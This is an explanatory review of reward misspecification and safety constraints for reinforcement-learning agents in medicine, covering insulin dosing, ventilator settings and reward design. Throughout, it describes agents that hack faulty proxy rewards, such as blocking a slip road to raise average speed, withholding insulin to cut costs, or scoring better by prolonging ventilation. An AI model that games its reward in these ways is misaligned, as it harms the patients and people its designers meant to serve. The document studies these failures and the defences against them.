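In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied what happens when an agent gets better at maximising a faulty reward. They built nine proxy rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, an Atari game and Fox and colleagues' diabetes environment. They paired each proxy with a "true" reward that the agent never received, and sorted the proxies' faults into three kinds.

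| Fault | What is wrong | Example from traffic control |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The proxy has the right terms in the wrong proportions | Too small a penalty for changing lanes |
| Ontological | The proxy uses a different quantity for the same idea | Average speed in place of journey time |
| Scope | The proxy covers only part of the area or period that matters | Speed near one junction only |

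Each has a parallel in diabetes. Most clinicians would say a risk function had the wrong weights if it treated 50 mg/dL as no more serious than 250. Average glucose is the wrong quantity for someone whose level swings between 40 and 300. A reward that counted only daytime readings would have the wrong scope, because an agent could let glucose fall dangerously at night without penalty.

The clearest example is the traffic case in which the proxy reward was average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge a car onto a motorway by slowing the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to brake, but average journey time also rose because the cars on the slip road never arrived.

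Pan and colleagues report that five of the nine proxies led to a drop in true reward, and that in four of these the agent's behaviour changed abruptly once its network passed a certain size. Only one of the four misweighted rewards caused a drop, compared with three of the four that used the wrong quantity. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible because a term with too little weight still influences the agent somewhat, while a quantity missing from the reward can't.

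In the diabetes simulator, Pan and colleagues used a measure of glucose risk as the proxy reward and the expected cost of treatment, including insulin and hospital visits, as the true reward. Larger networks lowered the risk of hypoglycaemia more than smaller ones did, but they gave more insulin. With an emergency visit for hypoglycaemia priced at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, the larger networks' treatment cost more overall. Behaviour changed gradually as network size increased.

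At those prices, avoiding one emergency visit pays for about 4,200 extra units of insulin, or about 12 weeks' supply for someone who uses 50 units a day. The larger networks must have used more extra insulin than that for each visit they avoided. The finding also depends on the price of insulin. If a unit cost $0.10, the break-even point would be 13,500 units, and the same treatment might have been cheaper.

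### When cost becomes the proxy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the same simulator but exchange the labels, making cost the proxy and health risk the true reward. When they trained an existing policy on cost alone, its health score fell from −72,600 to −599,000 (higher is better).

Pan and colleagues' cost calculation suggests a reason, because the only hospital charge it includes is for hypoglycaemia. If the proxy in *Correlated Proxies* has the same form, an agent that withholds insulin saves money on both the drug and emergencies caused by low glucose, and is charged nothing for the damage from high glucose.

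Which quantity in the simulator counts as the proxy depends on whose intent the reward should serve, and the simulator does not settle that. Pan and colleagues take the side of a patient who cannot easily afford insulin and might choose the cheapest plan over the safest. For this patient, an agent that keeps lowering risk at ever greater expense is doing the wrong thing. Laidlaw and colleagues take the patient's health as the goal, as most doctors would. An agent that both papers would call safe but expensive is therefore misaligned in the first paper and close to ideal in the second.

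Neither true reward convincingly represents what a patient wants. The cost measure equates a severe hypoglycaemic episode with a $1,350 bill. Under the health measure, even the smallest reduction in risk justifies any expense. Someone on a tight budget more plausibly wants the lowest risk they can afford. A designer could write that objective as minimum health risk subject to a limit on expected monthly spending, and both papers' true rewards are only proxies for it.

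### Defining reward hacking by a correlation that fails

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a definition of reward hacking that excludes agents that do badly because they maximise a useless reward. Their definition starts with a baseline policy, meaning an existing way of acting. In the diabetes experiments, the baseline imitates a conventional controller that sets the dose according to how far glucose is from a target, how long it has been away and how fast it is changing.

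Their definition has two parts. A reward P counts as a proxy for the true reward R if the two are positively correlated over the states and actions that the baseline produces:

r = average of [(P − mean of P) / SD of P] × [(R − mean of R) / SD of R], with r above zero

SD is the standard deviation, and all the averages come from the baseline's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs if a policy that optimises P achieves less true reward than the baseline.

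The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial fits this description, since having fewer extra heartbeats was associated with a lower risk of death until doctors used drugs to suppress them. Pan and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation, where agents scored badly on the true reward even though the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases.

One advantage of the definition is that researchers can check whether an agent meets it whenever they can measure the true reward. However, the result depends on the baseline. An agent with a health score of −70,000 would not count as reward hacking, because the baseline scored −72,600, even though an agent trained directly on health reached −43,400. With a poor baseline, even quite harmful treatment would not count as reward hacking.

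### Staying close to the baseline

If the correlation holds only in situations that the baseline produces, one remedy is to keep the agent near those situations. Regularisation does this by subtracting a penalty from the reward when the agent departs from the baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues compare two ways of measuring how far the agent has departed.

One penalty compares action distributions. For each state the agent reaches, it measures how much the probabilities of the possible doses differ from the baseline's. Developers of language models commonly use this kind of penalty. The other compares occupancy measures, which record how often a policy leads to each combination of state and action. The choice between them matters when small changes accumulate. An agent that gives slightly less insulin than the baseline at every step has nearly the same action distribution. After a day, however,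 the patient's glucose may be far outside the healthy range, in states the baseline seldom reaches, and only comparing occupancy measures detects this.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for the second method. With both gains measured relative to the baseline, in standard deviations,

gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r

The χ² (chi-squared) term measures how much the new policy's occupancy differs from the baseline's. For each state and action, the new policy's frequency is divided by the baseline's. χ² is the average of this ratio, weighted by the new policy's frequencies, minus 1. For example, if the new policy doubles the baseline frequency of every state and action it visits, χ² is 1.

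Suppose r is 0.8. If the agent improves the proxy by 0.4 standard deviations with a χ² of 0.25, the true reward must rise by at least (0.4 − 0.3) / 0.8, or 0.125 standard deviations. If the same improvement comes with a χ² of 1, the bound is (0.4 − 0.6) / 0.8, or −0.25, so the true reward could fall. A stronger correlation lets the agent move further from the baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalties on action distributions cannot offer a comparable guarantee in general.

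To use the method, they train a second neural network to tell the agent's states and doses from the baseline's. They use its output to estimate the ratio of frequencies, and subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the agent does something the baseline rarely did. They train the two networks alternately.

The table gives health scores in thousands for the diabetes simulator, each the median of five training runs. KL divergence, the usual measure of difference between distributions, penalises very unusual behaviour less severely than χ² does.

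| Training | Health score |
|---|---|
| Baseline policy | −72.6 |
| Cost alone | −599.0 |
| Cost, with action distributions held close (KL) | −73.4 |
| Cost, with action distributions held close (χ²) | −74.8 |
| Cost, with occupancy held close (KL) | −48.9 |
| Cost, with occupancy held close (χ²) | −47.6 |
| Health risk itself | −43.4 |

Penalties on action distributions prevented the disaster but left patients no better off than under the baseline. Penalties on occupancy produced about 86 percent of the improvement gained by training on health risk, even though the agent was still rewarded for lowering cost. Within the range of glucose levels that the baseline usually produces, cheaper treatment was evidently also healthier, perhaps because avoiding emergencies both saves money and protects patients.

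The table makes the method look better by giving the result for the best of the seven weights that Laidlaw and colleagues tried for the χ² occupancy penalty, which they identified using the true reward. A designer who could measure the true reward would have less need for a proxy. Three of the weights beat the baseline, which was the conventional controller. The other four did worse than it, with health scores between −93,300 and −164,000, which is reward hacking by the paper's own definition. The theory gives a formula for the weight, but it requires r, which nobody can calculate without some measurements of the true reward.

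Laidlaw and colleagues agree that limits only move the problem, but their own method also moves it, to the choice of a baseline and a penalty weight. This may be a good trade in diabetes, where conventional controllers already work reasonably well and a designer can observe how they behave. The method also needs fresh data from the agent throughout training, which is easy to get in a simulator. The researchers leave its use with recorded data to future work, so it is not yet a solution for the sepsis agents.

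### Repairing a reward with feedback

Regularisation leaves the faulty reward in place and limits how far the agent can pursue it. Another approach corrects the reward using people's judgements of the agent's behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies this approach to the same diabetes problem. The proxy is the cost of insulin and hospital visits, and the true reward is a standard measure of health risk. The paper also tests other cases, including a pandemic simulator whose proxy omits the political damage lockdowns cause, so the agent keeps strict rules in force even when infections are low.

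Clinician feedback can help set the penalty for high glucose. Suppose one virtual patient uses 40 units of insulin a day, costing $12.80, and stays in range. Another uses 10 units, costing $3.20, and spends the day near 300 mg/dL. Neither goes to hospital, so the cost reward is $9.60 higher for the second patient. A clinician who looks at both glucose records will prefer the first, which implies that the penalty for a day near 300 should be more than $9.60. Comparisons with other doses and glucose levels would narrow down the amount.

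Repairing a proxy reward using people's comparisons of patient records is easier than asking a clinician for a weight, because people can usually say which of two records is better without putting a number on the difference. It is also likely to need fewer judgements than learning a whole new reward when most of the original is sound. But the comparisons can correct only faults that appear in the records. If nobody sees a record in which a patient's glucose falls dangerously low at night, the repaired reward may still fail to penalise it.

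Who judges matters as much here as it did for the two definitions of true reward. A patient who pays for their own insulin might accept a day near 200 mg/dL to save $9.60, but a clinician would not. If the designer pools their answers, the repaired reward will trade off health and money in a way that neither of them chose.

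## Insulin dosing: limits on low blood glucose

The rewards in the diabetes simulator all traded low glucose against either high glucose or money. Low glucose is also an obvious candidate for a limit, because it can do serious harm within minutes to hours, whereas high glucose does most of its harm over years. Glucose that has been at 250 mg/dL for a few hours can still be corrected in time, but a few hours at 35 mg/dL may be too long.

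Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, cite research linking severe hypoglycaemia to three times the usual five-year mortality in people with diabetes. They describe the typical aim of treatment as minimising high glucose without ever letting low glucose occur, which they say nobody can fully achieve. An agent could be sure of never causing low glucose only if it gave no insulin, and people with type 1 diabetes need insulin to live. The limit therefore has to allow some risk, and somebody has to judge from noisy records whether a policy stays within it.

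### A limit on the learning algorithm

An expected-cost limit applies to a policy's true average harm, which designers can only estimate. A lucky run of days can make a dangerous policy look safe. Thomas and colleagues address this by placing the requirement on the algorithm that produces the policy. Their paper, a version of which appeared in *Science* in 2019, calls an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

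Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the data, and a(D) is the policy that algorithm a produces from them. The function g measures unacceptable behaviour, scaled so that anything above zero breaks the limit, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. If many clinics ran the algorithm on their own data with δ at 0.05, no more than about one in 20 should receive a policy that breaks the limit.

The user chooses g and δ. For insulin, the user supplies a score for the low glucose in each day's record, and g is the expected score under the new policy minus the expected score under the old one. The user has to recognise a bad day but does not need to know which doses cause one. The algorithm's designer has to make the inequality hold, and the general method has four steps:

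1. Divide the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to find the policy with the highest estimated reward among those likely to pass the test in step 3.
3. On the second part, calculate an upper bound on g, which is the average of g plus t × s/√n. Here s is the standard deviation, n is the number of records, and t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on δ.
4. Return the policy if the bound is zero or less. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

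The test needs fresh data because the search favours policies that happened to do well on the first part of the data. Suppose a candidate reduces the daily low-glucose score by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15. With 100 test days, the bound is −0.02 + 1.66 × 0.15/10, or about 0.005, so the candidate fails even though its estimated effect is favourable. With 400 days and the same average, the bound is about −0.008 and the candidate passes.

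When the algorithm finds no solution, the patient stays on the existing treatment. The algorithm may find no solution because there is too little data or because no policy meets the requirement, and the user cannot tell which from the output.

### The insulin-calculator experiment

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on a formula that people with type 1 diabetes use before meals:

dose = (glucose − target) / CF + carbohydrate / CR

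CF is the fall in glucose expected from one unit of insulin, and CR is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit covers. Both differ between people, and doctors set them partly by guesswork. For someone 60 mg/dL above target who is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate, a CF of 12.5 and a CR of 10 give a dose of 10.8 units, while a CF of 10 and a CR of 8.5 give 13.1 units. In the experiment's virtual adult, the first pair was close to ideal and the second caused frequent hypoglycaemia.

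The simulated doctor chose a range for each number, 10 to 15 for CF and 8.5 to 11 for CR, and the patient used a random pair of values from these ranges each day. The algorithm could then replace them with one of 27 combinations of narrower ranges, each covering a quarter of the original area. Its reward penalised the squared distance of glucose from 108 mg/dL, twice as heavily below this level as above it. The limit used a second score, which counted only the penalty for glucose below 108 mg/dL, and δ was 0.05.

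Because there were only 27 candidates, the researchers tested each one on all the data instead of dividing it. They made each test stricter by dividing δ by 28, to account for the 27 candidates and the existing ranges. This keeps the chance of any error among the 28 bounds at or below 5 percent.

Choosing the settings at random each day made the candidates easy to evaluate. The settings on about 45 of the 180 days should fall inside any one candidate's range, and its performance can be measured directly from those days. A far smaller share of the sepsis records was usable in the Gottesman study. Thomas and colleagues used a rough model of the patient to reduce noise further, although the settings that worked best in that model would have caused frequent lows in the patient being treated.

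They ran 200 trials and compared the results with those of an algorithm that chose from the same 27 candidates by estimated reward alone. That algorithm always changed the settings, and with little data it often made low glucose more common. It needed about 75 days of data before at least 95 percent of its choices were safe by this measure. The Seldonian algorithm never made low glucose more common. It changed the settings sometimes with a month of data, frequently with 100 to 150 days, and almost always with six months.

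With no failures in 200 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Without the rough model, the Seldonian algorithm sometimes led to more low blood glucose, but in well under 5 percent of trials.

The comparison algorithm's reward already penalised low blood glucose more than high, and the algorithm became fairly safe with more data and the same weights. Most of its early mistakes therefore came from noisy estimates. The experiment is good evidence for testing a policy before adopting it, but weaker evidence that a limit is a better way to specify the goal than a weight.

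### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee is relative to the existing treatment, so if the doctor's settings already cause frequent lows, a policy that causes just as many can satisfy it. Thomas and colleagues give a variant in which the user sets an absolute ceiling on the probability of a bad day, which would suit such a patient better.

It also applies only to the chosen score, which is a proxy. A glucose reading of 90 mg/dL is healthy but adds 0.2 to the score because it is below 108, while a reading of 54 adds 1.8. A policy that removed ten readings of 90 and added one of 54 would improve the score and could pass the test. A score that counted only readings below 70 mg/dL would avoid this problem but give the algorithm fewer informative readings.

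The 5 percent figure is approximate because the t-test assumes that the average of the data is close to normally distributed. The researchers therefore call their method quasi-Seldonian. Hoeffding's inequality is a strict alternative that does not need this assumption, but it usually requires too much data. It needs about 15,000 days of data, or 41 years, to bound the share of days with a serious low to within 1 percentage point of the observed share. The t-test needs about 1,300 days if lows occur on 5 percent of days.

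Both methods treat past and future days as independent draws from the same distribution. A growth spurt, an illness or a new exercise routine would break that assumption. Repeated use also adds risk. If a clinic updated the settings every six months for five years, and each update had an independent 5 percent chance of making lows more common, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 40 percent.

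### Correcting the dose after the agent has chosen it

A Seldonian test approves or rejects a whole policy but does not check individual doses once the policy is in use. *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhao, Chaw and colleagues, 2025) combines a reward designed to discourage low blood glucose with a separate module that adjusts each dose. Its agent receives an hour of glucose readings and no information about meals.

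The reward starts from

r = (1 − risk/180)²

where risk is a glucose risk index that reaches zero at 112.5 mg/dL. The agent receives all of r when glucose is between 70 and 180, half of it between 50 and 70 or above 180, and nothing below 50. Because the reward is never negative, the agent gains nothing by ending an episode early.

A reading of 49 earns nothing and a reading of 400 earns 0.23, so a single severe low scores lower than even very high glucose. But rewards add up over time, and two readings of 185 lose 1.09 points compared with perfect control, while one reading of 49 loses 1 point. With readings every three minutes, the agent could therefore allow a brief severe low to avoid six minutes slightly above the target range.

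The dose-correction module multiplies the agent's dose by

(latest reading / 112.5) × (latest reading / previous reading)²

If glucose has fallen from 95 to 90, the module cuts the dose to 72 percent of what the agent chose. It stops insulin when glucose is below 80. It also reduces doses at night, when lows are common, because the agent does not receive the time of day and so cannot learn to do this itself.

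This formula can also raise the dose. If glucose has risen from 290 to 300, the module nearly triples the dose the agent chose, without checking how much insulin is still active from earlier doses. The same oversight caused hypoglycaemia in the Basu study. A module meant only for safety would multiply the dose by at most 1.

Zhao and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of 30 virtual patients and tested it for ten days. The median patient spent 87.5 percent of the time in range, 0.75 percent below 70 and 11.75 percent above 180, and no patient went below 50. The corresponding medians for a conventional controller that received meal information were 76.5, 2.9 and 20.1 percent.

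It is unclear which of the two protections, the reward or the module, limited low blood glucose. The researchers switched ten training techniques on and off in one virtual patient, but tested neither protection alone. They describe one day when insulin stopped around dinner because earlier doses had been excessive and glucose was low. They consider this evidence that the agent does not depend solely on the module, but the module also stops insulin when glucose is low, so it could have caused the stop.

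### Protecting a patient while the agent learns

Each of these policies took more than 4,000 simulated days to train, or over a decade of a real patient's life. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, designed a method for learning in the patient without causing dangerous glucose levels along the way. It mixes the agent's dose with that of a conventional controller:

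dose = β × (controller's dose) + (1 − β) × (agent's dose)

The controller uses a model of the patient to plan several doses ahead and excludes any plan that it predicts will take glucose outside set bounds. The patient receives a weighted average of the doses proposed by the controller and the agent, where β is the controller's weight. β starts close to 1. For example, if β is 0.95, the patient gets 2.2 units when the controller proposes 2 and the agent proposes 6. A neural network lowers β as the agent gains experience, and can keep it high in conditions that the agent has rarely met.

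In the first 100 training episodes of a simulated glucose task, the mixed policy never crossed the bounds. The conventional controller alone also had no failures, but it could not adapt to the patient. An agent trained with no limit crossed the bounds in 19 episodes on average. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a standard algorithm for expected-cost limits, crossed them in 8, because it had to fail before it could learn to avoid failure. CPO still failed during training even after pre-training on the controller's model.

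The protection depends on that model. Tian and colleagues varied two of the patient's physiological parameters and found that failures occurred only when both were about three-eighths of their assumed values or lower. The controller itself caused those failures because its predictions were wrong for such an unusual patient.

### Limits that did not transfer to new patients

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested whether limits learned on one patient hold for others. They used eight algorithms for constrained problems, including CPO and several that use Lagrange multipliers. Their simulator covers type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes with a pump and type 2 diabetes without a pump, each in children, adolescents and adults. For each of the nine combinations of diabetes category and age group, they trained each algorithm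 on one virtual patient and tested it on nine others.

The test patients differed in body weight, sensitivity to insulin, absorption of food and other traits that the agents could not observe. The children weighed between 24 and 46 kilograms. Tests lasted seven days, compared with one day for each training episode. The agents recommended food and single doses of insulin (boluses), while the simulator supplied a fixed background dose.

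Kwon and colleagues' examples of safety requirements are a time in range above 80 percent and a risk index below 5. The ranges in the table leave out one algorithm, PCPO, which kept glucose in range only 37 percent of the time even for the patient it was trained on.

| | Training patient | New patients |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 82.8–89.4% | 74.1–77.7% |
| Risk index | 3.3–4.8 | 5.7–6.6 |
| Algorithms meeting both requirements | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

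The drop is consistent, but its importance depends on the threshold used to judge it. The seven algorithms still kept glucose in range more than 70 percent of the time, the usual clinical minimum. The researchers trained on a single patient because individual patient data are scarce, but this is a severe test, and agents trained on a varied group might transfer better.

The algorithms trained with a different limit from these requirements, a ceiling of 100 on the expected total cost of an episode. The cost combined low glucose, high glucose and rapid changes. When glucose is steady, the published formula gives a reading of 50 mg/dL about the same cost as a reading of 280. The risk function that Fox and colleagues used treats 50 as equivalent to 400, so it penalises lows much more heavily relative to highs.

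An agent can therefore meet the ceiling by keeping highs rare while allowing many lows. The new patients with type 1 diabetes had this pattern, with average rates across the seven algorithms of 11.9 percent for low-glucose events and 2.6 percent for high-glucose events. These rates and time in range do not add up to 100 percent, so they are not simply shares of time. A separate limit on lows would have addressed the imbalance directly, though it might also have failed to transfer.

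### Checking each dose before the patient receives it

Kwon and colleagues then added two kinds of shield without retraining the agents. A rule-based shield acts on current readings:

- below 70 mg/dL, it blocks boluses and makes the patient eat;
- below 100 and falling, it blocks boluses;
- above 250, it forces a correction dose if less than 2 units of insulin are still active.

The predictive shield forecasts glucose two hours ahead for the agent's most likely boluses, each combined with every meal size. It penalises any choice predicted to take glucose below 80 or too high. The forecasting model adapts to each patient using samples of their data, so the shield has information about new patients that the agents' training lacked.

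The predictive shield makes an unsafe dose less likely but does not strictly block it. It subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of the dose's probability, with the penalty chosen separately for each algorithm. If an unsafe dose has a 90 percent probability and a safe one has 10 percent, subtracting 5 leaves the unsafe dose with a probability of nearly 6 percent, and subtracting 15 makes it negligible. The researchers also switch off the forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small errors in that range led to repeated, unnecessary corrections.

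They prove that if a dose passes the check and the forecast has a given probability of overestimating glucose by no more than 10 mg/dL throughout the two hours, glucose has at least that probability of staying at or above 70 mg/dL. That margin is about twice the typical forecast error of 4.4 mg/dL in their main accuracy test. In another test, on unseen patients with type 1 diabetes, the average error was 13 mg/dL for adults, 16 for adolescents and 30 for children. Errors that large would often break the assumption, especially in children.

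The shield can also choose only among doses that the agent considers. It did little to improve PCPO's time in range in type 1 diabetes, which stayed near 35 percent. It contributed substantially to the other algorithms' dosing, intervening in 28 to 34 percent of decisions. The shield took over 30 times as long to run as the agents alone, although the five minutes between decisions allow some time for this.

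### Fewer lows at the cost of more highs

Strict limits on low glucose can leave glucose too high, which is a common objection to them. The results for new patients with type 1 diabetes, averaged over the same seven algorithms, show this effect.

| | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events | Time in range | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 11.9% | 2.6% | 78.8% | 5.6 |
| Rule-based shield | 2.7% | 12.0% | 75.7% | 8.3 |
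| Predictive shield | 7.3% | 1.9% | 84.1% | 4.2 |

The rule-based shield prevented most of the lows but made highs more than four times as common. Kwon and colleagues conclude that fixed rules often replace one danger with another. However, their shield makes patients eat when glucose is low and forces extra insulin when it is very high. They describe a cycle in which a correction dose overshoots, the shield responds with food, and glucose climbs again. A shield that only blocked insulin might have produced fewer highs.

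The predictive shield did better on time in range and the risk index, which supports the reply that better forecasts can ease the trade-off. Kwon and colleagues also say that it reduced both lows and highs for every algorithm, but their type 1 results show fewer lows for all eight and slightly more highs for four. With PPO-Lag, one of the algorithms that use a Lagrange multiplier, lows fell from 13.3 to 4.0 percent and highs rose from 2.0 to 2.4 percent, an exchange few clinicians would object to.

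The predictive shield still allowed more than twice as many lows as the rule-based one. For a patient who has lost consciousness from low glucose before, the rule-based shield might be safer despite the extra highs. The published event rates are not enough to determine this, because they count all readings below 70 together, and a reading of 40 is far more dangerous than one of 68.

Commercial insulin pumps already use limits of this kind. Kwon and colleagues modelled their rules on threshold suspend, a pump feature that interrupts insulin delivery when glucose is low, and on dose calculators that account for insulin still active from earlier doses. But their simulated shield blocks only boluses, so background insulin continues whatever the glucose level. Threshold suspend stops background insulin too, so the rule-based shield's poor results are weak evidence against that feature.

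## Ventilator and stroke treatment: choosing the outcome to reward

A ventilator breathes for patients whose own breathing is failing, but its settings can injure them. One setting, positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP), is the pressure the machine keeps in the lungs at the end of each breath. Too little lets parts of the lung collapse, and too much reduces how much blood the heart pumps. Another setting is the share of oxygen in the air. Too little damages the organs, and too much is toxic to the lungs. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) note that doctors have no agreed best value for either setting.

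### Survival at the end, or oxygen every hour

Rewarding a ventilation agent only for survival causes the same difficulty as in sepsis, on a larger scale. Admissions in the Roggeveen study lasted 12.8 days on average, so the agent would receive one reward for about 307 hourly decisions. Rewarding hourly changes in oxygen or organ function instead would give far more feedback, but these measures are proxies. Raising PEEP can improve the oxygen reading while reducing how much blood the heart pumps, so an agent rewarded only for oxygen might raise PEEP too far.

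Many designs reward both the final outcome and intermediate progress. Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to promote 90-day survival and added an intermediate reward for improving vital signs. The designer then has to decide how to weight the two rewards relative to each other.

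In a hypothetical example, a higher PEEP adds 2 points of intermediate reward but lowers the chance of survival by 3 percentage points. If survival is worth +10 and death −10, the lower chance of survival reduces the expected final reward by 0.6 points, so the agent chooses the higher PEEP. If the designer multiplies the final reward by four, the reduction is 2.4 points and the agent chooses the lower PEEP.

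### Testing a policy under other weights

Roggeveen and colleagues tested how much this choice matters, using the records of 1,118 admissions for severe COVID-19 in the Netherlands. Their intermediate reward used changes in dead space (the share of each breath that takes no part in gas exchange) and in blood oxygen relative to the oxygen supplied. The final reward combined death, length of stay and where the patient went after hospital. They used length of stay as a stand-in for quality of life because they had too little information about patients after discharge.

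They trained 69,120 models with six relative weights for the two parts, from 0.25 to 8. From each model they derived two policies. One always takes the action with the highest expected reward, and the other can move PEEP or oxygen by only one level at a time. This gave 138,240 policies, of which 17,182 performed well under the weights used in training. They then scored those 17,182 policies under the other five weights, a procedure they call cross off-policy evaluation. Only 9,635 still performed well, and the other 44 percent failed.

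Some of the failures may be due to chance, because with so many policies and only about 335 test admissions, some will score well by luck and then do worse on any further test. The second test also used the same patients as the first, so a policy that matched a few lucky survivors could pass both.

A policy could pass and still not be sensible. One model that scored in the top tenth, with positive results under every weight, was biased against combining moderately high PEEP with very high oxygen. Roggeveen and colleagues found this bias only by examining the model's ratings of each treatment, and they thought it could rule the model out for clinical use.

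Designers who choose policies that do well under all six weights don't have to defend a single weight, but this approach favours compromises. A patient who cares about survival above everything else might be better served by a policy that performs poorly when length of stay is weighted heavily. Roggeveen and colleagues suggest building patients' own preferences into the reward, which would mean choosing a weight with the patient.

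Their one-level restriction is a hard limit on sudden changes, like the vasopressor limits discussed earlier, and has the same drawback. They acknowledge that doctors can sometimes do better than the restricted policy because it cannot recommend a large jump. But the agent decides every hour, so it can cross several levels much sooner than a sepsis agent that decides every four hours.

### Rewarding days off the ventilator

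Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, worked with intensive care doctors to find a better measure of final outcome than death. They argue that survival depends heavily on the underlying disease and is a poor measure of how well doctors set the ventilator. Trials often count ventilator-free days instead. A patient who comes off the ventilator after 10 days and is alive at day 28 has 18 ventilator-free days, and a patient who dies on the ventilator has none.

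For the intermediate reward, the doctors chose safe ranges and weights for seven measurements:

| Measurement | Safe range | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Blood acidity (pH) | 7.30–7.45 | 2 |
| Oxygen pressure in arterial blood (mm Hg) | 55–80 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation, from a blood sample (%) | 88–96 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation, from a skin sensor (%) | 88–96 | 2 |
| Carbon dioxide pressure in arterial blood (mm Hg) | 28–55 | 2 |
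| Mean arterial pressure (mm Hg) | 60–109 | 1 |
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 70–109 | 1 |

Each hour, the agent receives the total weight of the measurements that are in range, divided by 12, the sum of all the weights, so this part of the reward is between 0 and 1. A pH of 7.29 reduces the reward as much as a pH of 6.9, although 6.9 is far more dangerous. Three of the measurements are of oxygen, and together they account for half of the total weight. Many healthy people breathing ordinary air would be above all three oxygen ranges, so the agent could lose half a point an hour for a patient whose lungs had recovered.

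An agent could collect this reward for longer by keeping patients on the ventilator, so Yousuf and colleagues subtract one point every hour. The full hourly reward is

(share of weights in range) − 1 + w × (ventilator-free days / 28)

where w is a weight the designer chooses, and some trials use 30 days instead of 28. The agent receives the last term at every hour of ventilation. Yousuf and colleagues found that paying it only at the end made the results very sensitive to w. If w was too high, the hourly measurements became irrelevant, and if it was too low, the agent did not connect the final outcome with its early decisions.

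They argue that an hourly reward does not encourage long ventilation, because ventilator-free days fall to zero as ventilation approaches the maximum. The formula does not fully support this. The table gives the total reward for two invented values of w if 80 percent of the weights are in range, using the discount factor of 0.99 per hour that they used for one of their agents.

| Course of treatment | w = 1 | w = 0.1 |
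|---|---|---|
| Off the ventilator after 2 days, survives | 27.9 | −4.1 |
| Off the ventilator after 8 days, survives | 44.0 | −11.0 |
| Off the ventilator after 14 days, survives | 29.0 | −14.5 |
| Dies on the ventilator after 1 day | −4.3 | −4.3 |

With the larger weight, eight days of ventilation scores better than two. A quick recovery scores best with the smaller weight, but dying on the first day scores better than surviving after eight days of ventilation. Fox and colleagues found the same flaw in their insulin reward, where ending the episode early avoided further penalties. Yousuf and colleagues put the value of the doctors' policy at −8.83, so the hourly penalties must on average have outweighed the reward for ventilator-free days. An agent that stays close to recorded treatment has little opportunity to exploit the flaw, but the same reward also determines its score.

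Researchers also differ in how they count ventilator-free days for patients who die. Some give zero to anyone who dies before day 28. Yousuf and colleagues instead count the days between leaving the ventilator and death, to distinguish these patients from those who die on the ventilator. By their count, a patient who leaves the ventilator on day 2 and dies on day 27 has 25 ventilator-free days, more than a survivor who needed ten days of ventilation, who has 18.

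### When survival drowns out the other terms

Yousuf and colleagues used the records of 12,572 patients to compare their reward with one that gave +100 for survival and −100 for death. They measured the correlation between each trained agent's value estimates and the safe-range reward. It was 0.37 for the agent trained with ventilator-free days and 0.04 for the agent trained with safe ranges and the survival reward, so the ranges had almost no influence on the second agent's estimates.

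The relative size of the rewards explains this. An average stay in the data lasted about 100 hours, so at a discount factor of 0.99, the difference between survival and death is worth 73 points at the start of the stay. Having 90 percent of the weights in range rather than 70 percent adds only 13 points.

The comparison shows that the two parts of the new reward are better balanced, but not that the agent treats patients better, since an agent trained partly on safe ranges should assign them high value. The two rewards did equally well on the main clinical aim, shorter ventilation, with a correlation of −0.33 between estimated value and length of ventilation for both.

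All three agents trained by Yousuf and colleagues had higher estimated values than the doctors. The agent with the highest estimate, −3.02, also departed furthest from recorded treatment, where estimates are least reliable. They thought clinicians were more likely to adopt the agent that scored −6.90, because it stayed closest to what doctors do. They restricted another agent to the 1,870 combinations of settings found in the records, out of 26,880 possible. They acknowledge that an agent may still propose unsafe settings if doctors have used them.

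### medR: a reward written by a language model

The position paper *Reward the Reward Designer* (Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup, 2025) argues that reward design is the bottleneck for reinforcement learning with clinical data. Games come with a score, but designers in medicine have to construct, check and interpret one. The paper calls on researchers to benchmark and publish reward designs as contributions in their own right.

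*medR* is an attempt to automate the work. A language model selects the measurements that matter for a disease, doctors check the selection, and the model then writes many candidate reward functions as computer code. Each has the form

γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state) − λ × (cost of treatment)

and combines three components:

- **Survival.** Φ is higher when the patient's measurements are closer to normal. Death itself does not appear in the reward.
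- **Confidence.** Old measurements count for less, since a normal heart rate from 12 hours ago is weak evidence that the patient is stable now.
- **Competence.** The agent pays for the intensity of treatment, so it should prefer the gentler of two treatments with the same effect.

The first part has the same form as the potential-based terms described earlier, which leave the best policy unchanged if Φ is zero at the end. However, *medR* has no separate reward for the outcome, and its published formula does not set Φ to zero at the end. Although the agent receives feedback every hour, the intermediate values cancel in the total, leaving the discounted value of the patient's last state minus the value of the first state and the penalty for treatment.

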